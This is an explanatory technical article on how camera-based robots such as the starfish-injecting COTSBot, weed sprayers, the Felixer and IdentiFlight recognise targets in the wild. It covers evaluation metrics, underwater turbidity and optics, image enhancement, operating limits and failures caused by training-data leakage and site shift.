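# How reliably robots recognise targets by camera in natural environments, and how they are tested before acting alone

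## How a robot goes from camera image to action

Several kinds of robot and automatic device use a camera to recognise a particular organism in the wild, then inject it, spray it with herbicide or poison it. The *target* is the kind of organism or object that the machine is built to act on. A *look-alike* is a non-target that resembles the target closely enough to be confused with it. The machine recognises targets using a *classifier*, a program that assigns an image or part of one to a class such as "starfish" or "not starfish", or a *detector*, which also locates the object within the image.

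The longest-running example targets the crown-of-thorns starfish, which eats coral on the Great Barrier Reef. An adult can eat up to 10 square metres of coral a year, according to Xinhua's *Scientists attract wild starfish using natural lure on Great Barrier Reef* (2026), and a fifth outbreak since the 1960s is now emerging in the reef's north. Control still depends on trained divers who find and inject the starfish one at a time. Two underwater vehicles from the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), COTSBot and its successor RangerBot, do the same job; QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* describes both.

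Four other machines raise the same problem. *AI-driven Dispensing of Coral Reseeding Devices for Broad-scale Restoration* (Raine, Olivastri and colleagues, 2025) presents a camera system that finds suitable seabed for a boat dropping young corals in ceramic holders. Weed sprayers open a nozzle when a detector finds a weed; *Robotic System with AI for Real Time Weed Detection, Canopy Aware Spraying* (Rasool, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) reports an indoor test of one on 15 potted hibiscus plants. The Felixer squirts a toxic gel onto passing feral cats, which then lick it off (PestSmart, *Felixer grooming traps*, 2020). IdentiFlight uses cameras on towers to stop wind turbines when an eagle comes near (Duerr, Parsons and colleagues, *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines*, 2023).

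### One pass over the reef

COTSBot is 1.35 metres long, weighs about 30 kilograms and swims without a tether. A pair of cameras points down at the coral and a third points forward for navigation. The robot uses an on-board processor to search more than seven images a second for starfish, then uses their positions to steer itself and its injector, as co-developer Matthew Dunbabin explained in Vision Systems Design's *Vision guided underwater robot to seek and destroy harmful starfish*.

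The first thing that can go wrong is the image, and no later step can restore detail the camera didn't capture. ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish* reports that the best height for the cameras was 1.1 metres above the top of the reef. The image loses focus if the cameras are closer, and coral and starfish blur into the same few pixels if they are much higher.

Next the detector draws a box around a possible starfish and attaches a *confidence score*, a number between 0 and 1. It can miss an animal half hidden under a ledge, or put a box around a coral. An early version of the software looked for spiky texture, but some corals are spiky too, so Dunbabin and his colleague Feras Dayoub switched to shape, structure and colour.

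Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* that the scores of deep networks are typically not calibrated probabilities. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so that answers scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. An object unlike anything in the training images can still receive a high score.

A robot with a moving camera can use many frames of the same animal instead of relying on one. In *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish*, Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke (2015) used a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about where the starfish is. Between frames, the program shifts every guess by the apparent motion of the image, then gives more weight to guesses where the classifier assigns a high probability of starfish. This helps against a stray error in a single frame, but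 much less when the same coral looks like a starfish in every frame, because those errors are not independent.

The robot then uses the score to decide whether to act. Under the simplest rule, it fires the needle if the score is above a threshold and otherwise moves on. A low threshold can make it target look-alikes, while a high one can make it miss real starfish. A later section covers this trade-off.

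In the final step, the robot injects the starfish. The injection arm reaches only 0.9 metres, less than the height at which the cameras work best, so the robot descends, fires the needle, retracts the arm and climbs back in about five seconds. Even when the robot has classified a starfish correctly, the needle can miss and lodge in the coral, and a diver then has to free it. For that reason, the team's laboratory tests included images of starfish embedded too deeply to be worth injecting. An accuracy figure usually measures how well the robot identifies starfish, not how well it judges whether to inject them.

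### Why a reef is harder than a factory

In a factory, engineers choose the lighting, the background, the camera position and the parts that can come down the line, so the robot only has to compare each object with a short list. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Mobile Robot Applications* (2018) explains that without those conditions, an object's position and orientation are uncontrolled, assumptions about colour are hard to justify, and the range of objects a robot might meet has no practical limit.

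A camera's viewpoint can vary widely within a single day's filming. *The CSIRO Crown-of-Thorn Starfish Detection Dataset* (Liu, Kusy and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 35,000 images from one day on one reef, taken by a camera under a board that a boat towed with a snorkeller holding on. (CSIRO is Australia's national science agency.) The camera was typically several metres from the reef, but the distance ranged from a few tens of centimetres to 10 metres or more, so a starfish could fill much of one frame and be tiny in another. Light, visibility and coral habitat also varied, and often only part of the animal was in view.

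The missing catalogue is probably the worst of these difficulties for a machine that acts. Sünderhauf and colleagues use the term *open-set* for conditions in which a robot meets classes of object that its training didn't cover. The program may assign these objects to a class it knows. The Felixer had a similar problem, although its first units used laser rangefinders instead of a camera. Its makers designed it for the desert, where a cat-like shape moving in a cat-like way was usually a cat. *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025) reports that units on Kangaroo Island and in the Queensland rainforest fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. The makers then added a camera with a trained classifier, but in the rainforest heavy rain splashed mud onto the camera and sensors until a ranger stood the unit on a piece of artificial grass.

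### Learning from labelled images

A current classifier is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values. Its programmers supply images, each paired with the correct answer, or *label*, instead of writing down what a starfish looks like. For each image, a training program compares the classifier's output with the label, measures the error and adjusts the values slightly to reduce it. The program goes through the whole collection many times.

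The *loss* measures the classifier's error. A common choice is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Raine and colleagues used a variant, the focal loss, which multiplies this by (1 − *p*)². An example with *p* = 0.9 then counts for a hundredth of its ordinary loss, and one with *p* = 0.5 for a quarter, so training concentrates on the hard cases. They also gave rarer classes more weight, because most of their seabed images showed places where the boat should not drop a coral.

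Whichever loss function is used, a classifier can learn only from what its images and labels contain. Dayoub began with hundreds of starfish pictures from YouTube and other sites, most of them flattering shots for tourists. The team got more useful images by fixing cameras to divers' equipment. Labels can also be doubtful because experts disagree about which seabed suits a young coral, and their disagreement carries over into a classifier trained on their answers.

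To get an unbiased score, a team divides its images into three sets. It uses the *training* set to adjust the values inside the classifier, and the *validation* set to make choices such as which version to keep, when to stop training and where to put the threshold. It leaves the *test* set untouched until those choices are final. A classifier can score very well on its training images by fitting chance details of those images, and a team that tries twenty versions on the test set and reports the best has partly fitted that set too.

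With video, how the images are divided matters as much as the number of sets. *A Real-time Edge-AI System for Reef Surveys* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) notes that the same starfish can appear in hundreds of frames. If the frames are shuffled at random, near-copies of the training images end up in the test set. Li and colleagues avoided this by keeping whole videos together, using three for training (24,554 images) and one for testing (11,005). They then compared four combinations of image size and processing method on the test video. Choosing a combination by those results would turn the test set into a validation set, though with only four candidates this probably inflates the score only slightly. The larger limit is that all the images came from one reef on one day in October 2021, so the score doesn't show how well the system would work on other reefs or in other seasons.

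### Counting the errors

Scoring needs a *ground truth*, a record of what was really there. For IdentiFlight, Duerr and colleagues had two raptor biologists review the images from a year at a Californian wind farm without knowing the program's answers, and a third settle disagreements. Setting the program's answers against the biologists' gives four counts, which together form a *confusion matrix*:

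| | Program: eagle | Program: not an eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists: eagle | 34,124 true positives (TP) | 10,201 false negatives (FN) |
| Biologists: not an eagle | 83,786 false positives (FP) | 482,295 true negatives (TN) |

All the usual measures come from these four numbers.

- Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 516,419 / 610,406 = 84.6 percent.
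- Recall, the share of real targets that the program finds: TP / (TP + FN) = 34,124 / 44,325 = 77.0 percent.
- Precision, the share of positive answers that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 34,124 / 117,910 = 28.9 percent.
- False positive rate, the share of non-targets that the program takes for targets: FP / (FP + TN) = 83,786 / 566,081 = 14.8 percent. Specificity is one minus this rate, here 85.2 percent.
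- F2, which combines precision and recall and favours recall: 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP) = 170,620 / 295,210 = 0.58.

The same program is thus 85 percent accurate overall but wrong seven times out of ten when it answers "eagle". Non-eagles, mainly ravens, were so much more common than eagles that even a modest error rate among them produced more false detections than correct ones. A program that always answered "not an eagle" would have been 92.7 percent accurate but would have protected no eagles.

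Errors are counted per record, and records are taken about once a second, so one raven that circles for a minute can produce dozens of errors. The biologists also labelled anything they could not definitively identify as an eagle "not an eagle", so some of the false positives may have been eagles in poor pictures.

Two systems with similar accuracy can also differ in how many of the right places they find. Raine and colleagues compared ways of deciding when to drop a coral, using an ecologist's decisions as ground truth. Classifying the whole image at once gave 76.6 percent accuracy, and classifying small patches and combining the results gave 77.8 percent. However, the whole-image method found only 38 percent of the places where the ecologist would have dropped a coral, while the patch method found 67 percent. The patch method's precision was about 60 percent, so roughly four in ten of its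 drops would have gone to places the ecologist had rejected. The paper's abstract reports 89.1 percent "accuracy" for patches, but its results section gives that figure as an average F1 score, which, unlike F2, weights precision and recall equally.

### When a box counts as a hit

A detector outputs a box, which almost never exactly matches the one an expert drew. The standard measure of agreement is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

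If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. If the offset is 50 pixels, they share 5,000 and cover 15,000, and the IoU falls to 0.33.

The cut-off determines whether the second box counts as a correct detection. Under Liu and colleagues' scoring method for their dataset, the program takes the predicted boxes in order of confidence and pairs each with the unmatched true box that it overlaps most. A prediction is a true positive if the IoU exceeds the cut-off and a false positive otherwise. Any true boxes left unmatched are false negatives. The final score is the average F2 over eleven cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.8. Our half-shifted box counts as correct only at the 0.3 cut-off.

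A loose box does little harm if a robot is only counting starfish, but it might be a problem if the robot has to inject them. The centre of that half-shifted box lies on the edge of the true one, so a needle aimed at the centre could miss an animal that counts as found under the most lenient cut-off.

This procedure has no true negatives, because nobody can count the places on a reef where a detector correctly drew no box. Accuracy and the false positive rate both use true negatives, so they are undefined for a detector until someone chooses a unit to count, such as the image or the candidate object. Any published "accuracy" for a starfish detector must rest on such a unit, and the figure means little unless the unit is stated.

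### Surveying and acting

Li and colleagues built their detector for surveys. It runs on a boat and groups the images of each suspected starfish into a sequence. Marine experts then review the sequences and mark each detection as true or false. An expert can dismiss a false positive in a few seconds, but may never see a starfish that the detector missed. Liu and colleagues therefore prioritised recall and chose the F2 score, which weights false negatives four times as heavily as false positives.

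A robot that injects starfish has no such screen between detecting a target and injecting it. Sünderhauf and colleagues write that "robotic vision translates images into actions". In Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2016), Dayoub said of COTSBot that "the goal is to avoid any false positives", meaning cases where the robot mistakes another creature for a starfish. His priority is the reverse of the survey's. It is reasonable because the plan was for divers to follow a few days later and deal with the starfish the robot had missed, whereas they could not undo an injection.

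A score that suits one use can therefore mislead in the other. For the same program, the eagle counts above give an F2 score of 0.58 but an F0.5 score of 0.33, because F0.5 reverses the weighting to favour precision.

COTSBot was originally meant to spot starfish and report their positions to divers, because killing one took ten or more injections, too complex a task for an underwater vehicle. Researchers at James Cook University then developed a poison, based on bile salts, that kills with one injection. IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* explains that a robot no longer had to keep track of which animals it had already injected and how often. The new poison, more than any gain in recognition, made it practical to let the robot act, but it also made false positives more serious.

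Machines that act on what they detect should not always favour precision. *Optimizing Navigation And Chemical Application in Precision Agriculture With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in weed control, false positives lead to over-spraying and false negatives to under-spraying. A farmer may tolerate some of each. For a coral boat, a false positive wastes a coral and a false negative misses a good site. IdentiFlight's priorities are the reverse of the starfish robot's, because a false positive stops a turbine for a few minutes, with some lost power and wear, while a false negative can leave the blades turning in front of an eagle.

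## What turbidity, light, depth and distance do to the image

The water between a camera and a starfish alters the picture before any software receives it. It does this by absorption and by scattering.

Water, algae and dissolved matter absorb light, which darkens the image. They absorb some wavelengths far more than others, so the colours also shift. Suspended particles scatter light, and *Beyond Aesthetics* (Ismiroglou, Bengtson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects the image. Some of the light from an object misses the camera. Some is deflected only slightly and reaches the sensor in the wrong place, which blurs the edges. Light that never touched the object also bounces off particles into the lens, and this *backscatter* adds a milky haze to the image.

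*Turbidity* is cloudiness caused by suspended particles. It is usually measured in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU), which depend on how much light a water sample scatters sideways.

### The image formation model

The standard description of an underwater image goes back to McGlamery in 1980 and Jaffe in 1990. As *Sea-ing Through Scattered Rays* (2025) sets out, their model adds three kinds of light at each pixel: the direct signal from the object, the slightly deflected light that causes blur, and the backscatter. Many later versions leave out the blur. Akkaynak and Treibitz revised the model in 2018, and *Osmosis* (2024) gives their version in a form equivalent to this:

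I = J · exp(−β_D · z) + B∞ · (1 − exp(−β_B · z))

- I is the brightness that the camera records at one pixel in one colour channel (red, green or blue).
- J is the brightness it would record with no water in the way.
- z is the distance from the camera to the object, in metres.
- β_D is the attenuation coefficient of the direct signal, per metre. A larger value means a faster loss.
- β_B is the backscatter coefficient, also per metre, which sets how fast the veil builds up.
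- B∞ is the brightness of open water with no object in view.

As the distance z grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second rises towards B∞, so a distant object fades into the colour of the water. *DeepSeeColor* (2023) adds that the backscattered light can become bright enough to saturate the camera.

Older versions used the same coefficient in both terms. According to *π-SUB* (2026), the coefficients differ because underwater scattering is mostly forward. Much of the light that particles deflect on its way from the object still enters the lens, so the direct signal fades more slowly than the total scattering would suggest, while backscatter fades at the full rate. According to *A Semi-supervised Physics-Aware Triple-Stream Underwater Image Enhancement Network* (2023), both coefficients also vary with the ambient light and the camera, and β_D varies with distance and the object's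 colour as well. A robot therefore can't measure them once and correct every later image with the same numbers.

For a rough estimate, a single number can replace both coefficients: c, the beam attenuation coefficient, which is absorption plus scattering per metre. The share of the direct signal that survives is then exp(−cz). At 1.1 metres, COTSBot's best viewing height:

- with c = 0.2 per metre, exp(−0.22) = 0.80, so 80 percent survives;
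- with c = 2 per metre, exp(−2.2) = 0.11, so 11 percent survives.

The veil of scattered light also makes a target harder to distinguish from its background. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a starfish arm would have a brightness of 0.5 without water and the coral behind it 0.2. Open water has a brightness of 0.4. In the clearer water the camera records 0.48 for the arm and 0.24 for the coral, about 61 steps apart in an image with 256 brightness levels. In the murkier water it records 0.41 and 0.38, only about 8 steps apart, and sensor noise can easily hide part of that difference.

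Both values of c are realistic for coastal water. A diver loses sight of a dark object when its contrast with the water falls to roughly 2 percent, which in this model happens at a distance of about 3.9/c. That is 20 metres for c = 0.2, which is good visibility on a coral reef, and 2 metres for c = 2, which is common in harbours and river mouths. *Underwater Optical Imaging for Automotive Wading* describes a murkier English canal, which looked completely opaque at 16 NTU, and estimates that an ordinary camera with its own lamp would see about 0.8 metres there. By the same rule, c would be near 5.

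Liu and colleagues must have collected their starfish images in water near the clear end of this range, because their camera was sometimes 10 metres from the reef. At that distance, 14 percent of the direct signal reaches the camera if c is 0.2, and practically none does if c is 2.

### Colour, flicker and blur

In most water, red light disappears first, then green and then blue (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023, *Is Underwater Image Enhancement All Object Detectors Need?*). Sunlight loses red on its way down to the reef, and the reflected light loses more on its way to the camera, so colour changes with both depth and distance. If the water attenuates red at 0.5 per metre and blue at 0.05, 22 percent of the red sunlight and 86 percent of the blue remain at a depth of 3 metres. At 12 metres, 0.2 percent of the red and 55 percent of the blue remain, and a reddish animal looks dark grey or blue.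 This matters for COTSBot because it uses colour as one of its cues.

Depth also changes the pattern of light. In shallow water, surface waves focus sunlight into bright bands that sweep across the coral. This sun flicker creates false edges that change from one frame to the next. Shadows under ledges also create false edges, though these stay still, and crown-of-thorns starfish often nestle between corals. At night, when the starfish feed most actively, the robot's lamps provide all the light, so near objects look bright and far ones vanish.

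Blur from the camera adds to blur from the water. Defocus spreads each point of the object over several pixels. Motion smears the object over a length equal to the camera's speed multiplied by the exposure time. The boat that towed Liu and colleagues' camera travelled at up to 5 knots, or 2.6 metres a second. At that speed, an exposure of a hundredth of a second would smear the reef by 2.6 centimetres. A shorter exposure reduces the smear but admits less light, so blur from fast movement is harder to avoid in dim water.

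On land, a few metres of air hardly weaken the light, although fog and dust add a veil much like the one underwater. Glare from low sun or a wet leaf saturates pixels, and processing cannot recover the detail in them. A hard shadow across a weed can look like the edge of a leaf. At night, wildlife cameras commonly use an infrared flash and record in shades of grey, so coat colour cannot help distinguish a feral cat from a native animal of similar size. The flash also weakens with the square of the distance.

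### Distance in pixels

Even in perfectly clear water, a distant object covers fewer pixels. The number of pixels across it is approximately

n = f · W / (p · z)

where f is the focal length of the lens, W the width of the object, p the width of one pixel on the sensor and z the distance. Vision Systems Design gives COTSBot's pixel width as 3.75 micrometres. If the lens had a focal length of 4 millimetres (an assumed figure), a starfish 30 centimetres wide would be about 290 pixels across at 1.1 metres, 64 at 5 metres and 32 at 10 metres. Fine detail goes first. A spine 4 millimetres thick would cover about four pixels at 1.1 metres and less than one at 5, so a starfish could still be large enough to find when its most distinctive feature had disappeared.

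*Robot Goes Fishing* (2023) describes a reef survey vehicle that kept at least 2 metres above the bottom to avoid damaging the coral. Many fish were only a few pixels wide in the images from its wide-angle lens. The earliest starfish-detection work, in 2005, also had errors when the camera was high above the bottom.

COTSBot needed clearance too. Dunbabin told ASME that if the robot had always flown at 0.9 metres, the reach of its needle, it would have had a high chance of hitting coral and getting stuck. Instead, it identifies starfish from 1.1 metres and then descends to inject them. If it identifies a starfish only once, before descending, any drift on the way down will throw off its aim.

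### How much detectors lose

Ismiroglou and colleagues ran a careful recent test of turbidity. They fixed stones, rubbish and other objects to a LEGO baseplate at the bottom of a tank, mounted four cameras around the rim, and added oat milk in steps to produce ten levels of turbidity. They did this for 33 arrangements of the objects, which gave 1,320 images. Because nothing moved between steps, they could outline every object in the clear-water images and reuse the outlines in the murky ones, where people could not have drawn them reliably.

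They then trained three programs to locate and outline objects, using 25 arrangements for training and 8 for testing. All three got worse as turbidity rose, even when the training images were as murky as the test images, so at least part of the loss must come from information that never reached the camera rather than from unfamiliarity with murky images. Adding murky images to the training set helped in murky water, but including the murkiest ones reduced performance in clear water, by different amounts for different programs. All objects had the same label, so the tank test measured how well the programs found and outlined objects, but not whether they could tell a target from a look-alike.

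In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on sea cucumbers, sea urchins, scallops and starfish, using 80 percent of a collection of 12,050 real underwater photographs. They then grouped the test images by measured properties such as sharpness and brightness, and scored the detector separately on each group.

| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
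| All | 0.845 | 0.801 |
| Low visibility | 0.830 | 0.759 |
| High visibility | 0.930 | 0.875 |
| Dark | 0.840 | 0.795 |
| Bright | 0.877 | 0.839 |
| Green water | 0.832 | 0.794 |
| Blue water | 0.899 | 0.880 |
| Mostly small objects | 0.829 | 0.747 |
| Mostly large objects | 0.879 | 0.869 |

Recall is 12 points lower in poor visibility than in good, which is the loss that matters most for a survey. Precision matters more for a robot that injects its targets. In clear images 7 of every 100 positive identifications were wrong, compared with 17 in murky ones, so the same robot with the same settings could make more than twice as many wrong injections per hundred on a murky day. The overall precision of 0.845 does not show this difference.

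Wille and colleagues did not vary one condition at a time, so the rows overlap. For example, 61 percent of the blue images also had high visibility, compared with 9 percent of the whole set, so the apparent advantage of blue water may come mostly from its clarity. They also divided the images at random, which may have put similar pictures in both the training and test sets. They had no categories for sun flicker or shadow.

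Turbidity and distance have to be considered together. In *Confined Space Underwater Positioning Using Collaborative Robots* (2025), experimenters clouded the water with talcum powder to test how well a camera could detect a printed black-and-white tag. The camera detected the tag clearly up to 2.58 NTU, but only sporadically at 3.74 NTU and 1.9 metres. A tag is a far easier target than a starfish, yet objects in the oat-milk tank stayed distinctly visible in the group of images that ran up to 10 NTU. The particles, distances and lighting all differed, so an operator can't judge from turbidity alone whether a camera will be able to detect its target.

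### Does image enhancement help?

Enhancement programs remove the colour cast, stretch the contrast and sharpen the edges to counter the effects of water. The results often look much better, but the evidence is divided on whether they help a detector.

Most of these comparisons use *average precision* (AP), which summarises precision over all levels of recall as the confidence threshold changes. mAP is the mean AP over several classes, and mAP50 is mAP with a box counted as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

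Wang and colleagues applied 18 enhancement methods to photographs of sea cucumbers, urchins, scallops and starfish, and retrained seven detectors on each version. All seven did best on the raw images. The widely used detector Faster R-CNN had an average precision (AP) of 43.5 percent on the raw images, 43.1 percent on the best enhanced version and 39.0 percent on the worst. The raw images ranked last on the usual measures of appearance. Histogram equalisation, a simple way of stretching contrast, ranked first but lowered Faster R-CNN's AP to 41.1 percent.

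In *Beneath the Surface*, Awad, Saleem and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with nine enhancement methods and a newer detector. On a small set of very murky plant images from the Great Lakes, the detector's mAP was 0.38 without enhancement and at most 0.37 with it. On a larger, clearer set, it was 0.62 without enhancement, and only one method equalled that. They suggest that enhancement adds noise and spreads out edges.

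Two papers report better detection after underwater images were enhanced. *RPL-UIE* (2026) presents a new enhancer that raised mAP50 from 63.0 to 65.4 percent on UDD, a public set of sea cucumber, urchin and scallop images. *Physics-Guided Spectral Distillation for Underwater Image Enhancement on Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) used the same set, which has 2,227 images, to test three large enhancers and three small ones trained to imitate them. All six improved on the raw images, and the best small one gained 3.22 points. Researchers have an interest in reporting gains for their own methods, but three of these six were existing designs, so that can't be the whole explanation. Both results come from one modest dataset, and the gains may not carry over to a reef.

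Some of the disagreement may come from missing human labels, a problem Lucas, Awad and colleagues (2025) point to in *Underwater Image Enhancement and Object Detection*. If people labelled the original murky pictures, they may have missed animals that become visible after enhancement. A detector that correctly finds one of these animals is then marked as producing a false positive. In *Understanding the influence of image enhancement on underwater object detection*, Saleem, Awad and colleagues (2025) found that when images were scored individually, most enhanced images did as well as or better than the originals, and a small share of bad ones lowered the overall score.

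How good an enhanced image looks is a poor guide to how well a detector will work on it. *Advancing Visual Reliability* (2026) reports a tank test at eight turbidity levels in which enhancement raised UCIQE, a common score for underwater image quality, by about 30 percent. But Ismiroglou and colleagues found that such scores had little or no correlation with how well their programs found objects. In a study of round gobies, an invasive fish, Saleem, Hromada and colleagues (*Enhancement as Augmentation*, 2026) found that the enhancer with the lowest quality scores improved detection the most. Training on a mix of original and enhanced images consistently helped in their study, and this seems safer than feeding enhanced images to a detector trained on raw ones.

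A change of a few points of AP in either direction is also small compared with the differences of 10 to 12 points in precision and recall between good and poor visibility in Wille and colleagues' table. Enhancement can make faint contrast easier for a detector to use, but it can't recover edges that the water has removed from the image.

### Lamps, altitude and other remedies

Lamps bring back red light and swamp sun flicker at short range. However, lamp light has to cross the water twice. *Effective Backscatter Approximation for Photometry in Murky Water* (2016) gives the direct signal as

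D = L · exp(−c(d₁ + d₂)) · cos θ / d₁²

where L is the lamp's strength, d₁ the distance from lamp to object, d₂ the distance from object to camera, and θ the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the surface. With the lamp beside the camera at 1.1 metres, the exponential factor is 0.64 in the clearer water and only 0.012 in the murkier.

A stronger lamp brightens the veil of scattered light by the same factor as the starfish, so it doesn't improve the contrast. Moving the lamp to one side works better, because its beam then crosses the camera's line of sight farther from the lens and doesn't light the particles just in front of it. A small robot working among corals can only carry a lamp so far to the side.

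Moving the camera closer is the most direct remedy. In murky water with c = 2, halving the distance from 1.1 metres to 0.55 raises the surviving signal from 11 to 33 percent. *On the modification of the SPARUS II AUV* (2021) explains that turbidity forces survey vehicles to work at close range, which requires low speed and precise control. A camera closer to the reef also covers a narrower strip of it.

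*Learning Underwater Active Perception in Simulation* (2025) describes a vehicle that predicts image quality and chooses its distance (0.5 to 3 metres) and lamp strength (0 to 100 percent). It stays farther away in clear water and moves closer in turbid water. In the simulated turbid water, a vehicle that always kept 2 metres away sometimes found no usable detail. The method has yet to be shown to work in real water, where mistakes near a reef have more serious consequences than in simulation.

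A stereo camera measures distance by matching the same point in two images. This lets the robot hold its height and work out an object's real size, which helps it reject a coral that is too small or too large to be a starfish. But matching needs visible texture, which murk removes. *Gaussian Splatting Underwater* (2026) found a related problem in programs that build a three-dimensional model from many photographs. One program rebuilt the haze as if it were solid, so its depth error grew from 99 millimetres in clear water to 848 millimetres at 7 NTU, nearly the full reach of COTSBot's needle. Its image-similarity score nevertheless improved over the same range.

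Murky water affects sonar less than it affects cameras. *Opti-Acoustic Scene Reconstruction in Highly Turbid Underwater Environments* (2025) combined the two to map model pier pilings in a tank, and the combination stayed stable in water where a camera-only program stopped working. Sonar can keep a robot from hitting the reef, but it doesn't provide the colour and fine texture that distinguish a starfish from a spiky coral. RangerBot's makers replaced an acoustic sensor costing about $35,000 with cameras, because Great Barrier Reef water is usually clear enough. That made the robot cheaper, but murky water can disrupt its navigation and target recognition at the same time.

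Developers can also train a detector on artificially degraded images. They usually take clear photographs, estimate the distance to each part of the scene and apply a formula like the one above, which fades and tints the picture but doesn't blur it. Ismiroglou and colleagues found that their programs still did well on many of these images, even when they looked worse than real murk, because the edges stayed sharp. A detector that passes a test on such images may therefore fail in real turbid water. Adding blur and uneven haze makes the simulation more realistic, but real murky images with labels made in clear water are better evidence.

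### Refusing to work in murky water

When these remedies aren't enough, the robot can measure c and refuse to act above a set limit. Suppose trials had shown acceptable error rates only while at least half the direct signal reached the camera. Then exp(−cz) must be at least 0.5, so c must not exceed 0.69/z. The limit is 0.63 per metre at 1.1 metres and 0.35 per metre at 2 metres, so a robot that has to fly higher needs clearer water to act. The robot's declared operating conditions should include this limit.

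An instrument that shines a beam across a fixed gap of water can measure c directly. A cheaper option is to estimate the water's condition from the robot's own pictures. In *Turbidivision*, Rudy and Wilson (2024) trained a program to estimate turbidity from underwater photographs, but they propose it for uses that tolerate lower accuracy, such as teaching and volunteer surveys. It would need much more testing before it could control a needle.

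Ismiroglou and colleagues offer another candidate, a score called PCD that measures how much edge structure an image retains. Of the scores they compared, it tracked the performance of their programs most closely, but they warn that it also depends on the scene. Bare sand has so little structure that in clear water it can score about the same as a textured reef in murky water. A robot using PCD alone might therefore stop over sand when the water is clear, yet continue over a reef when it is murky.

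The robot also has to repeat the check at every target, and preferably again after descending. Water that is clear at the start of a dive can be cloudy an hour later when the tide turns, and a robot hovering close to the bottom can stir up sediment with its thrusters just before it fires.

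## Limited training data, look-alike species and new places

A classifier can misidentify an animal even in a sharp picture taken in clear water, because training adjusts it to use any feature that reduces its errors on the training images, whether or not that feature belongs to the animal. If most of the starfish pictures come from one dive over pale sand, the classifier learns to treat pale sand as evidence of starfish. A feature like this is called a *spurious cue*. Other examples are the season, the time of day and the colour cast of one camera.

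*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial labelling program recognised a cow in a pasture with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the program's five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

Small training sets make such coincidences more likely. Suppose a background detail appears in half of all images, whether or not they show starfish. In 10 independent images, the chance that it appears with every starfish and in no other picture is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If an image contains 10,000 such details, about ten will perfectly separate the pictures with starfish from those without. With 30 independent images, the chance for each detail falls to about 1 in a billion. But frames from one dive aren't independent, so 1,000 of them may reduce the risk of coincidence no more than a handful of pictures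 from different reefs.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use. If the test images come from the same dives, cameras and season as the training images, there is almost no shift, and a classifier that relies on spurious cues can still score highly.

### Leakage between training and test images

Splitting the frames at random into training and test sets hides the problem most thoroughly. Suppose a team randomly assigns 80 percent of its frames to training, and one starfish appears in *k* frames. The probability that a test frame of that starfish has no near-copy in the training set is about 0.2^(*k*−1), because the other *k* − 1 frames must all have landed in the test set too. With three frames per starfish, 96 percent of test frames have a near-copy in the training set, and with ten, practically all do. This *leakage* means the classifier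 has in effect already trained on the test images, so it can score well by memorising scenes.

Keeping whole videos together, as Li and colleagues did, prevents this, but photographs often lack the records needed to group them. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes a way to group 48,364 archived images from British camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Only 38 percent of the images had file names that identified the burst, or the camera and time, so Fergus also compared every pair of images and linked those that looked similar enough. If A resembled B and B resembled C, all three went into the same set. A later check found no near-copies across the sets, but 16 to 18 percent of the validation and test images still shared a camera view with a training image.

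Fergus then tested the classifier on pictures from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project with a separate archive. Of 21,640 candidate images, 1,039 were exact copies of images in the first archive. Fergus removed every sequence that contained a copy, although the check would have missed resized copies. The classifier had an average F1 of 0.991 on the original test set, but was right on only 88.8 percent of the remaining MammalWeb images. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first test used pictures already cropped to the animal, but someone who saw only the first figure would expect almost no errors.

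Schneider and colleagues, whose results Fergus summarises, trained six networks on 47,279 images from Canadian parks and tested them at both familiar and unfamiliar locations. The best network was 95.6 percent accurate at the training locations and 68.7 percent accurate elsewhere, so its error rate was about seven times as high at unfamiliar locations.

The right way to split data between training and testing depends on where the robot will operate. Splitting by individual animal or by day can show how well it will work on a reef included in its training data. If it will visit new reefs, the team has to leave whole reefs out of training and test on those.

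### Familiar and unfamiliar sites

Beery and colleagues designed their study to isolate the effect of place. They used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. All the sites were in one region with the same species. They reserved nine sites for testing and one for validation. For the other ten, they trained on images from even-numbered days and tested on images from odd-numbered days.

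| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped images, using the most confident answer in each burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

The error rate more than doubled in every row. Cropping out most of the background removed over half the errors at both kinds of site, but the relative gap remained. Differences in lighting, camera angle and distance probably explain some of the gap. The mix of species is unlikely to explain it, because it was similar in the two test sets.

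Using all the available images from each training site, rather than a quarter of them, raised the classifier's accuracy on cropped animals at new sites only slightly, from 80.6 to 83.4 percent. Performance at new sites dropped less for locating animals than for naming them. One detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 77.6 percent at familiar sites to 71.4 percent at new ones, and the gap nearly vanished when the detector could use a whole burst of images.

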